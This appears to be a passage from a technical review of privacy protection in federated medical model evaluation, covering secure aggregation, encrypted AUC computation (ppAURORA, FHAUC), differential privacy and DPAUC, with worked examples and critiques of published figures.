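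US law gives hospitals covered by HIPAA two ways to show that health data are no longer identifiable. Under "safe harbor", the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and full dates, and must not actually know that anyone could identify a patient from what remains. Under "expert determination", a qualified person documents that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is very small. Neither method was designed for model weights, but expert determination fits them better because an expert can test a model with attacks like SACRO-ML's, while checking for listed identifiers reveals little about what a network has memorised.

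Checking results against safe harbor's list of 18 identifiers can also miss the privacy risk in small groups. Safe harbor allows "90 or older" as an age category, so a report that all three patients in that category have the disease contains none of the listed identifiers. A hospital that relied on the list alone could release a figure that its minimum count would have blocked.

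## Secure aggregation and encrypted computation

Rounding and minimum counts limit what a hospital releases, but the coordinator still sees each figure and which hospital it came from. With secure aggregation, the coordinator learns the total over all hospitals but no single hospital's contribution. Other cryptographic methods can hide even the totals and reveal only the final AUC.

### Random masks that cancel

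Suppose hospitals A, B and C test a model and find 38, 47 and 21 true positives. The coordinator needs only the sum, 106. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number from 0 to 999, called a mask, and keeps it from the coordinator. A and B choose 612, A and C choose 275, and B and C choose 733. In each pair, the hospital that comes first alphabetically adds the mask to its count, and the other subtracts it. Everyone works with remainders after division by 1,000, so 1,106 becomes 106 and −987 becomes 13.

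| Hospital | True positives | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 38 + 612 + 275 | 925 |
| B | 47 | 47 − 612 + 733 | 168 |
| C | 21 | 21 − 275 − 733 | 13 |

The three messages add up to 1,106, which leaves 106. Every mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the masks cancel. In general, hospital $u$ with count $x_u$ sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{uv} - \sum_{v<u} s_{vu} \pmod R$$

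where $s_{uv}$ is the mask that hospitals $u$ and $v$ share, and $R$ is 1,000 here. A's message of 925 tells the coordinator nothing on its own, because any count from 0 to 999 could have produced it with equal probability. $R$ has to be larger than the largest possible total, or the total itself would wrap round.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, built a full protocol on this idea for training models on phones. A model with ten million weights needs ten million masks per pair of participants, so each pair agrees on one short secret and both sides expand it into the same long list of random-looking numbers. They can agree on the secret through the coordinator without revealing it to the coordinator by using Diffie-Hellman key agreement, a standard technique. With 1,024 participants each contributing about a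 million 16-bit numbers, the protocol needs 1.73 times as much communication as sending the numbers openly.

In secure aggregation, each participant's overhead grows with the number of participants. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presents protocols in which it grows much more slowly. This improvement matters when thousands of phones take part, but hardly matters for ten hospitals.

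A malicious coordinator could cheat by inventing participants. If it ran B and C itself, it could subtract their counts from the total and get A's. To prevent this, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) requires participants to register their identities and sign their messages. This is awkward for phones but easy for hospitals, which usually know who else is in the federation.

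### When a hospital drops out

If C loses its connection before sending its number, the remaining messages add up to 93 instead of the true 85, because nothing cancels the masks that A and B share with C. With more realistic numbers, the result would be meaningless. The protocol therefore lets the other hospitals rebuild a missing hospital's masks through secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces that are useless until someone collects enough of them.

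Suppose C's secret is 7 and any two hospitals should be able to recover it. C picks a random slope, 4, and draws the line $7 + 4x$. It gives A the height at $x = 1$, which is 11, and B the height at $x = 2$, which is 15. Many lines pass through either point, but A and B can combine their points to find the only line through both, whose height at $x = 0$ is 7. The real protocol uses modular arithmetic so that one piece alone reveals nothing about the secret.

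Secret sharing can expose C's count if C was only slow. Once the coordinator has rebuilt C's masks, it can add them to C's late message of 13 to get 13 + 275 + 733 = 1,021, which leaves C's true count of 21. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by having each hospital add another mask, which it chooses alone and also splits into pieces. After the deadline, the coordinator must declare each hospital present or missing. The others then hand over their pieces of the secret used to generate a missing hospital's shared masks, or their pieces of a present hospital's private mask. An honest hospital never hands over both for the same hospital, so at least one mask always covers each count.

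How many hospitals must finish the protocol depends on how far they trust the coordinator. With ten hospitals, six must finish if the coordinator follows the protocol but is curious about the data, about seven if it might lie about who dropped out, and about eight if it can also read the memory of some hospitals' computers. Flower, the framework that Xu and Cormode used, lets a project adjust how many dropouts its protocol tolerates, but tolerating more weakens the protection against collusion. If six hospitals are enough to rebuild a missing hospital's secrets, six hospitals working with the coordinator can also unmask the other four.

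### Model updates and test counts

Model updates are decimals, so a hospital first limits them to a fixed range and rounds them to whole numbers. If hospital $k$ has $n_k$ patients and its update is $\Delta_k$, it sends masked versions of $n_k$ and $n_k\Delta_k$. The coordinator learns only the two sums and divides them to get the average update, weighted by patients:

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{\sum_k n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

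This makes gradient reconstruction much harder but doesn't protect the finished global model from membership inference.

Test counts are simpler because they are already whole numbers. If each hospital masks its four counts at 100 thresholds, the coordinator gets 400 exact totals. In cross-site evaluation with three hospitals, the coordinator would see four sets of totals, one per model, instead of 12 separate results, but the hospitals would still receive each other's models.

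Secure aggregation can also help with small groups. If each of ten hospitals has three patients aged 90 or over, no hospital could safely publish its own results for that group, but a masked sum covers all 30 patients.

The summed counts also give an approximate AUC, as in Xu and Cormode's histogram method. But the coordinator then sees the totals at every threshold, which reveal most of the ROC curve. Two other methods release only the AUC.

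### ppAURORA: merging hidden scores

Ünal, Pfeifer and Akgün (2021) introduced *ppAUC*, later renamed ppAURORA, a method for computing the exact AUC over all hospitals' patients. It replaces the coordinator with three servers that must not share the data they receive with each other. Two hold the data in split form, and the third helps with the calculations.

1. Each hospital sorts its patients from highest to lowest prediction score. It splits every score and diagnosis into two random-looking parts that add up to the true value, and sends one part to each of the two main servers.
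2. The servers merge the hospitals' lists two at a time until they have one sorted list of all patients. They can compare two hidden scores and swap them if necessary without learning either score or whether they swapped them.
3. They go down the list, adding up the area under the curve, still in split form.
4. Each server returns its part of the result, and the hospitals add the parts to get the AUC.

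ppAURORA includes a version that handles tied scores correctly. If five sick and five healthy patients all have the same score, the AUC should be 0.5, but a method that ignores ties could give anything from 0 to 1, depending on the order in which the patients are listed. On data from a competition to predict how leukaemia patients respond to treatment, ppAURORA gave an AUC of 0.693, the same as an ordinary calculation.

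Merging the hospitals' patient lists takes most of the time, and the work grows roughly with the square of the number of patients. Ünal and colleagues let users speed up the merge by moving several patients to the merged list between rounds of swapping, but this makes it easier for a server to guess which hospital's list a patient came from.

| Hospitals | Patients at each | Patients moved per round | Seconds, ignoring ties | Seconds, handling ties |
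|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 250 | 1 | 26 | 34 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 1 | 598 | 627 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 101 | 35 | 70 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 1 | 2,578 | 2,557 |

The security proof covers one curious server, even if that server colludes with any number of hospitals. If the two main servers collude, they can add their parts and read every patient's score and diagnosis. Three independent organisations therefore have to run the servers, and the hospitals have to accept that patient-level data leave their sites, although in a form that no single server can read.

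### FHAUC: calculating with encrypted counts

FHAUC, a method by Baykara and colleagues, needs only one coordinator and never sends out patient-level data. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows encrypted numbers to be added and multiplied. Anyone can multiply an encrypted 6 by an encrypted 4 to get an encrypted 24, but only someone with the private key can read the answer. Division is difficult under this kind of encryption, and much of FHAUC's design is meant to avoid it.

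1. The coordinator picks a hospital at random to create a pair of keys. That hospital gives the coordinator the public key, which it needs for the calculations, and gives every other hospital the same private key.
2. Each hospital runs the model and counts its true and false positives at a set of agreed thresholds, from high to low.
3. For each threshold $i$, it works out $T_i = TP_i + TP_{i-1}$ and $F_i = FP_i - FP_{i-1}$. It encrypts these, along with its total numbers of sick and healthy patients, and sends them to the coordinator.
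4. The coordinator adds up the hospitals' encrypted numbers.
5. It multiplies the summed $T_i$ by the summed $F_i$ at each threshold and adds the products. This gives the top of the AUC formula from the first section, $\text{num} = \sum_i T_iF_i$. It also calculates the bottom, $\text{denom} = 2PN$, where $P$ and $N$ are the total numbers of sick and healthy patients.
6. It picks two random numbers, $c$ and $d$, and sends the hospitals encrypted versions of $\text{num}\cdot d + \text{denom}\cdot c$ and $\text{denom}\cdot d$, along with the plain value of $c/d$.
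7. Each hospital decrypts the two numbers, divides them and subtracts $c/d$:

$$\frac{\text{num}\cdot d + \text{denom}\cdot c}{\text{denom}\cdot d} - \frac{c}{d} = \frac{\text{num}}{\text{denom}} \approx \text{AUC}$$

For the first section's ten patients and three thresholds, num is 43 and denom is 48. If the coordinator picks $c = 3$ and $d = 5$, the hospitals decrypt 359 and 240. They calculate 359/240 − 3/5 = 0.896, which is 43/48. (The list of steps in the FHAUC paper leaves out the 2 in the denominator. Without it the answer would be 1.79, which is impossible for an AUC. The paper's formula includes the 2 and its reported results are sensible, so this is probably a slip in the write-up.)

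The AUC estimate is approximate because the counts cover only some thresholds. In Baykara and colleagues' tests on samples of just 100 records, with 25 to 100 thresholds, the estimates were within 0.004 of the exact AUC.

A second version protects against a malicious coordinator. The hospitals disguise their counts with random numbers they all know, put them in a random order, and have the coordinator do the whole calculation twice with different disguises. If the coordinator omits or changes a hospital's counts, the two answers won't match. With 100 thresholds and the settings used in the timing tests, Baykara and colleagues put the chance of undetected tampering at about one in $2^{60}$. The second calculation nearly doubles the coordinator's computing time.

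### Checking the speed comparison

Baykara and colleagues report that FHAUC estimated the AUC for 100 parties in 0.68 seconds, matching the true AUC with 99.93 per cent accuracy. By comparison, they say, ppAURORA took about 1,400 seconds on 8,000 samples from eight parties.

The 1,400-second figure doesn't match the preprint by Ünal and colleagues, which gives 598 or 627 seconds for that case. Slower connections don't seem to explain the difference. In their tests, spreading the servers across three European cities made the method 12 to 14 times slower than keeping them in one region, which would raise those times to roughly two hours. The figure may come from the published version, *ppAURORA* (Ünal, Pfeifer and Akgün, 2023), which Baykara and colleagues cite.

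FHAUC is clearly much faster either way, but the 0.68 seconds covers only the coordinator's calculations on one processor core, not the time the hospitals spend running the model, encrypting their counts and sending them. Speed also matters little for a test that hospitals run once a month. With 2,000 patients in total, ppAURORA takes about half a minute and gives the exact answer. A better basis for choosing is whether the hospitals can find three independent servers, or trust each other not to collude with a server.

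### How complete is FHAUC's privacy?

Baykara and colleagues say FHAUC provides "complete data privacy", but, as the first section explained, any hospital could give the coordinator the shared key, which would expose every other hospital's counts at every threshold. Among 100 hospitals, one dishonest employee or hacked computer would be enough to leak the key. The version for malicious coordinators has the same weakness, because each hospital also knows the random numbers that disguise the counts.

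Threshold encryption, which Bonawitz and colleagues mention as another way to do secure aggregation, gives each party only part of the key, so several have to cooperate to decrypt anything.

| Method | What each hospital sends | What comes out | Who could expose one hospital's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Masked counts | Summed counts | The coordinator with enough hospitals to rebuild the masks |
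| ppAURORA | Scores and diagnoses in two parts | Exact AUC | Two of the three servers |
| FHAUC | Encrypted counts | Approximate AUC | The coordinator with any one hospital |

Encryption protects the numbers used to compute the AUC, but FHAUC releases the final AUC without noise, so someone who knows the rest of the test set can still work out a missing diagnosis from it.

The random numbers $c$ and $d$ are meant to hide the denominator, which can reveal another hospital's patient numbers. Suppose two hospitals take part, and one with 20 sick and 60 healthy patients learns that $P \times N$ is 6,683. That number is the product of two primes, 41 and 163, so the totals must be 41 sick and 163 healthy patients, and the other hospital must have 21 sick and 103 healthy. Multiplying by a random $d$ hides the 6,683. With very small test sets, however, the AUC itself can reveal the denominator. An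 AUC of 0.895833 is 43/48, and no other fraction with a denominator below 25,000 rounds to that value, so $2PN$ is almost certainly 48 or a multiple of it.

### What a total can still reveal

A total can reveal something about every hospital at once. If the hospitals' false negatives add up to zero, anyone with the model learns that, at every hospital, all the test patients it classified as healthy really were healthy.

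Background knowledge can also link part of a total to one hospital. Bonawitz and colleagues give the example of a language model for phones, where a summed update can show that someone typed a certain word but not who typed it. But if only one hospital in a federation treats children, the total for patients under 16 is that hospital's own result, even if the others add masked zeros to it.

With only two hospitals, each can subtract its own count from a published total to get the other's. If hospital A finds 38 true positives and the total is 85, hospital B must have found 47. Masking still hides both counts from the coordinator. The coordinator could also withhold the total so that neither hospital learns the other's count, but most federations want to share it. With three hospitals, subtraction gives each one only the sum of the other two counts, unless two hospitals share their counts to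 work out the third's.

Repeated runs allow the same subtraction in larger groups. Suppose A, B and C complete a test with a total of 106 true positives, and C then withdraws. If A and B rerun the test and get 85, the coordinator can tell that C had 21. The cryptography does not detect this, because each run is secure by itself. A federation can prevent the leak by releasing only one total per test.

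### Hidden totals and clinical validation

Baykara and colleagues treat a hospital's own AUC as sensitive information that the coordinator shouldn't learn. But a coordinator that sees only pooled results can miss a failure at one hospital. Suppose ten hospitals test 100 patients each, and the model is right about 90 patients at nine of them but only 60 at the tenth. The pooled accuracy is 0.87, the same as if the model were right about 87 patients at every hospital. A regulator who saw only that figure could approve the model for all ten.

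Summing within groups of hospitals recovers some of the lost information. In two groups of five, the accuracies would be 0.90 and 0.84. With pairs, four pairs would score 0.90 and one would score 0.75. That is a much clearer warning, but each hospital in a pair could work out its partner's result. Groups of three or four are probably the smallest worth considering. Grouping hospitals by a suspected cause of poor accuracy, such as the make of scanner, is most useful because a low score suggests where to look. The groups have to stay fixed, because a coordinator that gets totals for A and B, for B and C, and for A and C can work out the result for each of the three hospitals.

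Secure aggregation protocols already use groups, but usually for purposes other than preserving clinical information. TurboAgg, for example, divides its users into groups to help reduce communication overhead, according to *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2022). Groups meant to preserve clinical information would need their own rules about who belongs to which group and how small a group may be.

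The coordinator can also calculate the mean and standard deviation of the hospitals' AUCs without seeing any individual AUC, if each hospital submits its AUC and the square of its AUC under masks. This protects privacy poorly when there are only three hospitals. If their AUCs were 0.89, 0.87 and 0.78, the hospital with 0.89 could use the exact mean and standard deviation to work out the other two values, though not which hospital each belonged to. With ten hospitals, no single hospital could do this.

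A simpler option is for each hospital to submit a masked 1 if its AUC falls below an agreed minimum and a masked 0 otherwise. If the total were 1, everyone would learn that the model had failed at one hospital. That hospital would already know, having computed its own result, and could stop using the model without telling anybody why. But if the developer needs to find out what went wrong, such as whether the scanner or the labels caused the failure, the hospital will have to identify itself and share more than a masked number.

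## Differential privacy for models and results

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's counts, but an exact total can still reveal a patient's diagnosis to someone who compares it with another total. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise, so that a published figure looks much the same with or without any one patient's record. Noise added during training protects patients whose records were used to train the model, and noise added to evaluation results protects the test patients.

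### What ε guarantees

The definition compares two neighbouring datasets, $D$ and $D'$, which differ in one patient's record. Let $M$ be a procedure that computes a figure and adds noise. It is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The privacy budget ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ. δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail, often about one divided by the number of patients. Noisy counts usually don't need this allowance, so their δ is 0.

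At an ε of 0.1, no output can be more than 1.11 times as likely with a patient's record as without it. At an ε of 1 the limit is 2.7 times, and at 8 it is nearly 3,000 times. An attacker who starts with even odds on whether a patient is in the dataset can therefore be right at most 52, 73 or 99.97 per cent of the time. These limits hold for any attack, even if the attacker knows every other patient's record. Real attacks usually do worse, so a large ε may still protect patients in practice, though its guarantee is very weak.

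### Adding noise to a count

The standard method for counts is the Laplace mechanism. It draws noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides:

$$\text{density}(z) = \frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|z|/b}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the most that one patient can change the figure, and $b$ is the noise scale. One patient changes a count by at most 1, so with ε = 1 the scale is 1, and the noise falls between −3 and 3 about 95 per cent of the time. With ε = 0.1, that range is −30 to 30.

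Adding noise weakens the subtraction attack on the three oldest patients in an earlier example. The model was right about 172 of the 203 patients and 171 of the 200 under 90, so it was right about one of the three. With noise of scale 1, the hospital might publish 173.4 and 170.2 instead. The difference is now 3.2, from which an attacker can learn almost nothing about the three patients. The overall accuracy changes only from 0.847 to 0.854.

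Repeated releases weaken the protection because an attacker can average out the noise. If the hospital published the same count 100 times with fresh noise of scale 1, the average would typically be off by about 0.14, and rounding it would give the true count. In differential privacy, the budgets of separate releases add up, so releases at $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ together use a total budget of $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$, and the 100 releases in this example use a total budget of 100.

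Anyone can round noisy counts, compute an AUC from them or publish them again without using more of the privacy budget. Budgets don't add up across separate groups of patients. If ten hospitals each use an ε of 1 on their own test patients, and no patient is at two of them, each patient's total is 1, not 10.

### Who adds the noise

If the hospitals don't trust the coordinator, each has to add enough noise to protect its own count before sending it. A total over ten hospitals then includes the noise from all ten counts. These random errors partly cancel, so the noise in the total is typically about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as large as the noise in one count.

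Secure aggregation allows the hospitals to divide a single portion of noise among themselves. In the version that Xu and Cormode use, each hospital adds a small random amount to its count, and these amounts sum to Laplace noise of the right size. The coordinator sees only the total, which is as accurate as if a trusted party had added the noise. But one hospital's share is too small to protect its count if the secure aggregation fails. Hospitals can also collude with the coordinator by revealing their shares, which the coordinator can then subtract. If three out of ten do so, 70 per cent of the noise variance remains. If a hospital drops out, its share of the noise is also lost, so a cautious federation would make every share somewhat larger.

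A weaker guarantee protects only the labels, so neighbouring datasets differ only in one patient's diagnosis. In the simplest version, which Sun and colleagues call randomised response, a site flips some diagnoses at random. At an ε of 1, it keeps each diagnosis with a probability of 73 per cent. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, a true AUC of 0.80 would appear as about 0.639. The coordinator knows the flipping rate and can correct for it by subtracting 0.5 from the observed AUC, dividing the resulting 0.139 by 0.462 (the difference between the probabilities of keeping and flipping a diagnosis), and adding 0.5 back to get 0.80. The correction also magnifies any chance error, which matters in small test sets.

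Label privacy doesn't hide prediction scores or who was in the test set, which can itself be sensitive. When Sun and colleagues also added noise to each score, the estimated AUC was 0.537 at an ε of 1 for the scores and 0.695 at an ε of 10, compared with a true AUC of 0.749.

### Training with clipped, noisy gradients

The usual way to protect training patients is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which changes each step of ordinary training:

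1. Pick a random batch of patients and compute a separate gradient for each one.
2. If a patient's gradient is longer than a fixed limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ to every number in the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and use the result to update the weights.

For a batch of $B$ patients with gradients $g_i$, the update uses

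$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

Clipping alone doesn't hide a record. The 62-year-old smoker in an earlier section had a weight gradient of (−43.4, −0.98, −0.7) and a bias gradient of −0.7. With $C$ set to 1, these shrink to (−1.00, −0.023, −0.016) and −0.016, but dividing the first number by the last still gives 62, apart from rounding. Clipping matters because it limits how much noise is needed to hide the patient. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is much larger than the bias gradient of −0.016, so the division no longer reveals the patient's age.

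Training takes many steps, and each one spends some budget. Software keeps track with methods that give a much lower total than simple addition.

Once a hospital has trained a model with differential privacy, it can send the model to any number of other hospitals without weakening the privacy guarantee for its patients. This suits cross-site evaluation, where every participant receives the weights and may keep them. Training a second model on the same patients does weaken the guarantee.

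Federations can also protect whole participants instead of single records. *Differentially private federated learning for localized control of infectious disease dynamics* (2026) did this for COVID-19 forecasts in German counties and found that an ε of about 2 gave a useful balance between privacy and accuracy in both November 2020 and March 2022. The study warns against treating 2 as a generally good value. That value is a particularly poor guide for hospitals because their federations typically have far fewer members than Germany's 400 or so counties.

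### What private training costs on medical data

The loss of accuracy varies too much for any single figure to be a safe guide. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025. It found that models for well-structured imaging tasks could keep most of their performance, but strict privacy budgets often caused severe losses, especially with more complex or less commonly studied data types.

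*Privacy-first health research with federated learning* (Sadilek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported an early result that looked very encouraging, though on an unusually easy task. It used logistic regression to predict survival for 299 heart-failure patients. The model has few weights, and one of its inputs is the length of follow-up, which tends to be short for patients who died. Adding noise centrally lowered the AUC only from 0.85 to 0.83, at an ε of 0.165. When participants added their own noise, the AUC was also 0.83, but the ε of 1.36 was for each round of training. By simple addition, 50 rounds would give a total ε of 68.

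More recent results show larger losses. *A federated multimodal deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.959 without protection and 0.929 with differential privacy. Some of the drop may have another cause, because secure aggregation alone lowered accuracy to 0.940, even though it should barely change the sums. The study also gives each setting a "leakage score" (0.4 with differential privacy), which can't be converted into an ε or compared with another study's privacy budget. *HIV-PrivFed*, a 2026 paper on HIV screening, recommends reporting the budget alongside predictive performance.

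Where the noise is added can matter more than the value of ε. In their autism study, Ubaida and colleagues combined predictions using a model with only two weights. At an ε of about 6.4, noise on those weights left the AUC at 0.703 but protected almost nothing. When they also added noise to the transmitted predictions, at the same nominal ε, the AUC fell from 0.690 to 0.519, close to guessing. A hospital therefore needs to know which numbers the privacy budget covers.

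### Small groups lose the most

Noise added during training hurts small groups more because the model has less evidence about them. Suppose a batch of 100 patients includes two with a rare condition. After clipping, those two can contribute at most $2C$ to the summed gradient in any one direction, while the other 98 can contribute up to $98C$. The noise is the same size for both groups, so it can easily hide what the model would have learned from the two.

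*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found in experiments that private training preserved accuracy for majority groups but sharply reduced it for underrepresented ones, in some cases to nearly zero. Mohammadi and colleagues also found that the losses differ across demographic groups, and that most medical studies don't check for this.

An undated web page, Tesseract Academy's *Foundational Research*, gives more specific figures for an ε that appears to be 0.25. Performance fell by 2.5 points for 6,150 Caucasian people, 4.4 points for 1,520 African Americans and 8.5 points for 153 Hispanic people. This is weak evidence, partly because chance can move an accuracy figure by several points in a group of 153. The page also reports that membership inference hardly worked on the model even without noise, so these groups lost accuracy for very little practical gain in privacy.

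A hospital should therefore test a privately trained model separately on its smaller patient groups, although releasing those results carries its own privacy risk.

### How well private models resist attack

Measured attacks often fail even when the formal guarantee is weak. *DIME* (2026) tested five membership attacks on image generators trained on 1,000 photographs of celebrities. All five fell to nearly chance level at ε values of 1, 4 and 10. At an ε of 10, the guarantee would allow an attack that is right more than 99.99 per cent of the time, so the noise protected against these attacks far better than the guarantee required.

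The paper overstates its findings when it calls DP-SGD a complete defence. The failure of five attacks doesn't rule out a stronger attack succeeding. An average attack success rate close to chance can also hide a few people whose data is exposed, as Knolle and colleagues showed for medical models trained without this protection. And because the tests used photographs, they provide little evidence of how well DP-SGD would protect hospital records.

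On medical data, Ubaida and colleagues attacked a network that was 30.5 percentage points more accurate on its training participants than on others. Two membership attacks scored about 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding noise to the predictions reduced the scores to 0.54 and 0.53, but the same noise made the combined diagnosis useless.

Georg Kaissis, one of the researchers behind Knolle and colleagues' study, calls differential privacy an effective safeguard and says that its changes "do not affect the model's calculations" (Technical University of Munich [TUM], 2026). The evidence supports the first statement much better than the second. Private training changes every update to the weights, and the studies above show that accuracy can fall sharply.

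### DPAUC: noise on every count

For evaluation results, the simplest approach is to add noise to the counts. Sun and colleagues' DPAUC does this in four steps:

1. Each site runs the model and counts its true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives at a set of agreed thresholds.
2. It adds Laplace noise to every count and sends the noisy counts to the coordinator.
3. The coordinator adds up the sites' counts at each threshold and computes the true and false positive rates.
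4. It draws the ROC curve and measures the area underneath.

The sites have to divide the budget among all the counts. With $T$ thresholds and a budget of $\varepsilon'$ for each count, the total is

$$\varepsilon = 4T\varepsilon'$$

With 100 thresholds and a total ε of 1, each count gets an $\varepsilon'$ of 0.0025, so its noise has a scale of 400. A hospital with 200 test patients might report 612 true positives or −350. The method can work only if the federation has enough patients that errors of this size hardly matter.

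Sun and colleagues tested it on 458,407 advertising records, where the true AUC was 0.7494. The table shows the average estimate and its standard deviation over 100 runs, with 100 thresholds.

| Sites | Records per site | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 45,800 | 0.7493 ± 0.0002 | 0.7482 ± 0.0016 |
| 1,000 | About 460 | 0.7481 ± 0.0023 | 0.7262 ± 0.0147 |

Both rows cover the same total number of records, but a thousand sites do worse because each adds its own full portion of noise. It made little difference whether the researchers spread the records randomly or gave each site records with similar scores.

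Fewer thresholds leave more of the privacy budget for each count but give a cruder curve. With ten sites and an ε of 1, ten thresholds gave a consistent but wrong result of 0.7249 ± 0.0006. Fifty thresholds gave 0.7488 ± 0.0013, which was better than the results with 25 or 200.

### Layered histograms need less noise

Xu and Cormode add noise to histograms of the scores instead, with one set for patients with the disease and one for those without it. Each set has several layers. The first layer divides the range of scores into two bins, the second into four, and so on. For 1,024 quantiles they use 12 layers, and the last has 4,096 bins.

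Each patient falls into exactly one bin per layer, so the sites divide the privacy budget among only 12 layers. At an ε of 1, the noise on each bin has a scale of 12. To count the patients above a threshold, the coordinator adds at most one bin from each layer, instead of up to 4,096 bins from the last layer. The noise in that count has a standard deviation of at most about 59, regardless of the number of hospitals. Under DPAUC with ten sites, the standard deviation is about 1,800.

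The noise scales of 400 and 12 are not directly comparable because the two methods define neighbouring datasets differently. Sun and colleagues count two datasets as neighbours if they differ in one label, while Xu and Cormode do so if one has a whole record that the other lacks. Changing a label in Xu and Cormode's histograms moves a patient from one set to the other, which counts as removing one record and adding another. Protecting that change at an ε of 1 would require noise of scale 24.

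Sun and colleagues use more noise than they need. They add enough to cover a change in all four counts at each threshold, but changing a label alters only two of them. For example, relabelling a flagged patient as positive turns a false positive into a true positive and leaves the other two counts the same. Noise of scale 200 would therefore be enough. Compared with that, the layered method's scale of 24 is about an eighth of the noise per number, not a thirty-third. Sun and colleagues claim only label privacy, but DPAUC's noise also protects whole records, because adding or removing a patient changes just one count per threshold.

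Xu and Cormode also tested their three datasets with noise added, at an ε of 1, 0.3 and 0.1. The area between the true and estimated curves grew as ε shrank but stayed small throughout, and it was smallest for the largest dataset, which has 581,000 rows. Apart from logarithmic factors, they prove that the error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{P\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{N\varepsilon}$$

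where $Q$ is the number of quantiles, and $P$ and $N$ are the numbers of patients with and without the disease. When a disease is rare, the middle term dominates. A standard deviation of 59 is about 1 per cent of 5,000 sick patients, but more than half of 100.

*Differentially Private Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions* tests its method on health data from 4,328 people, using a model that predicts heart disease. The method uses a similar layered scheme, in which the noise grows with the logarithm of the number of thresholds. At an ε of 0.5, the noisy ROC curve differed visibly from the true one and doubled back on itself. Smoothing it into a curve that never falls brought it much closer to the true curve. Smoothing uses only the noisy figures, so it uses no extra privacy budget.

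### DPAUC on small test sets

Few hospital federations have 458,407 test patients. Baykara and colleagues tested DPAUC on smaller samples of the same advertising data and compared it with FHAUC, their encrypted method, which adds no noise to the result. These are their figures for 15 parties and 50 thresholds:

| Records | True AUC | DPAUC, ε = 1 | DPAUC, ε = 8 | FHAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.765 | 66 ± 605 | −6.9 ± 81 | 0.761 |
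| 1,000 | 0.7525 | −8.5 ± 1,237 | 0.457 ± 6.38 | 0.752 |
| 10,000 | 0.746 | 1.03 ± 0.95 | 0.755 ± 0.050 | 0.746 |
| 458,407 | 0.745 | 0.745 ± 0.010 | 0.745 ± 0.001 | 0.745 |

An AUC must lie between 0 and 1, but DPAUC can produce values outside that range because it divides by noisy totals. At an ε of 8, the noise on each summed count has a standard deviation of about 137, while 1,000 of these records contain only about 256 positives. The noisy total can therefore be close to zero or negative, and dividing by it gives an enormous or negative result. The coordinator could cap the estimate at 1 without weakening the privacy guarantee, but the capped estimate would be no more informative.

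Baykara and colleagues' version of DPAUC seems noisier than the original. On the full dataset, with 50 thresholds and an ε of 1, they report a standard deviation of 0.010, whereas Sun and colleagues report 0.0013. Baykara and colleagues used 15 sites rather than ten, but that should raise the standard deviation by only about a fifth. Their version may be noisier because they divided by a single noisy total for the whole curve. Sun and colleagues compute a separate total at each threshold, which lets the errors partly cancel. The small-sample figures may therefore exaggerate the problem, but noise of 137 on a count of 256 would make any version useless.

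The comparison with FHAUC is also uneven, since FHAUC is accurate partly because its result has no differential privacy.

For small test sets, it may be better to combine the two ideas by computing the AUC under encryption and adding noise only to the final figure. With 256 positives and more negatives, changing one patient's score moves the AUC by at most 1/256, or 0.004. At an ε of 1, noise of about that scale would protect the score, and protecting the diagnosis too would take somewhat more. *Differentially Private Empirical Cumulative Distribution Functions* suggests the same approach for a measure of calibration. If the number of sick patients is secret, the amount of noise can't depend on it, so the hospitals would have to agree on a minimum beforehand. With a minimum of 20, the scale would be at least 0.05, which is still a lot for an AUC. The coordinator also wouldn't get an ROC curve.

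### Does DPAUC need a trusted server?

Sun and colleagues explicitly treat the server in DPAUC as untrusted. Every site adds noise before sending anything, so a coordinator that ignores the protocol still sees only noisy counts. Baykara and colleagues say that DPAUC requires a trusted central party, but it doesn't need one for privacy.

Their criticism is fair if it concerns the correctness of the result. A malicious coordinator could leave out a hospital's counts or report an invented AUC. Differential privacy is not designed to prevent this, and DPAUC gives the hospitals no way to detect it.

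Their other objection, that DPAUC reveals facts about each site, is correct. At every threshold, a hospital's true positives and false negatives add up to its number of sick patients, so the coordinator gets 100 noisy versions of the same number and can average them. At an ε of 1, the noise in each version has a standard deviation of 800, and averaging reduces it to 80. When Baykara and colleagues ran this attack, their error had a standard deviation of 80.42 for the number of sick patients and about 110 for a hospital's total number of patients.

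How much this reveals depends on the hospital's size. An error of 110 is large for a hospital with 200 test patients but tiny for one with 100,000. Baykara and colleagues give the second error as 0.0011 per cent, but it is 0.11 per cent; they apparently wrote the fraction 0.0011 as a percentage. With a large test set, the coordinator can also estimate the hospital's own AUC.

None of this breaks DPAUC's guarantee, which covers individual patients, not hospital totals. A hospital that wants to hide its size or AUC also needs secure aggregation, which lets the hospitals split the noise among themselves, as in Xu and Cormode's method.

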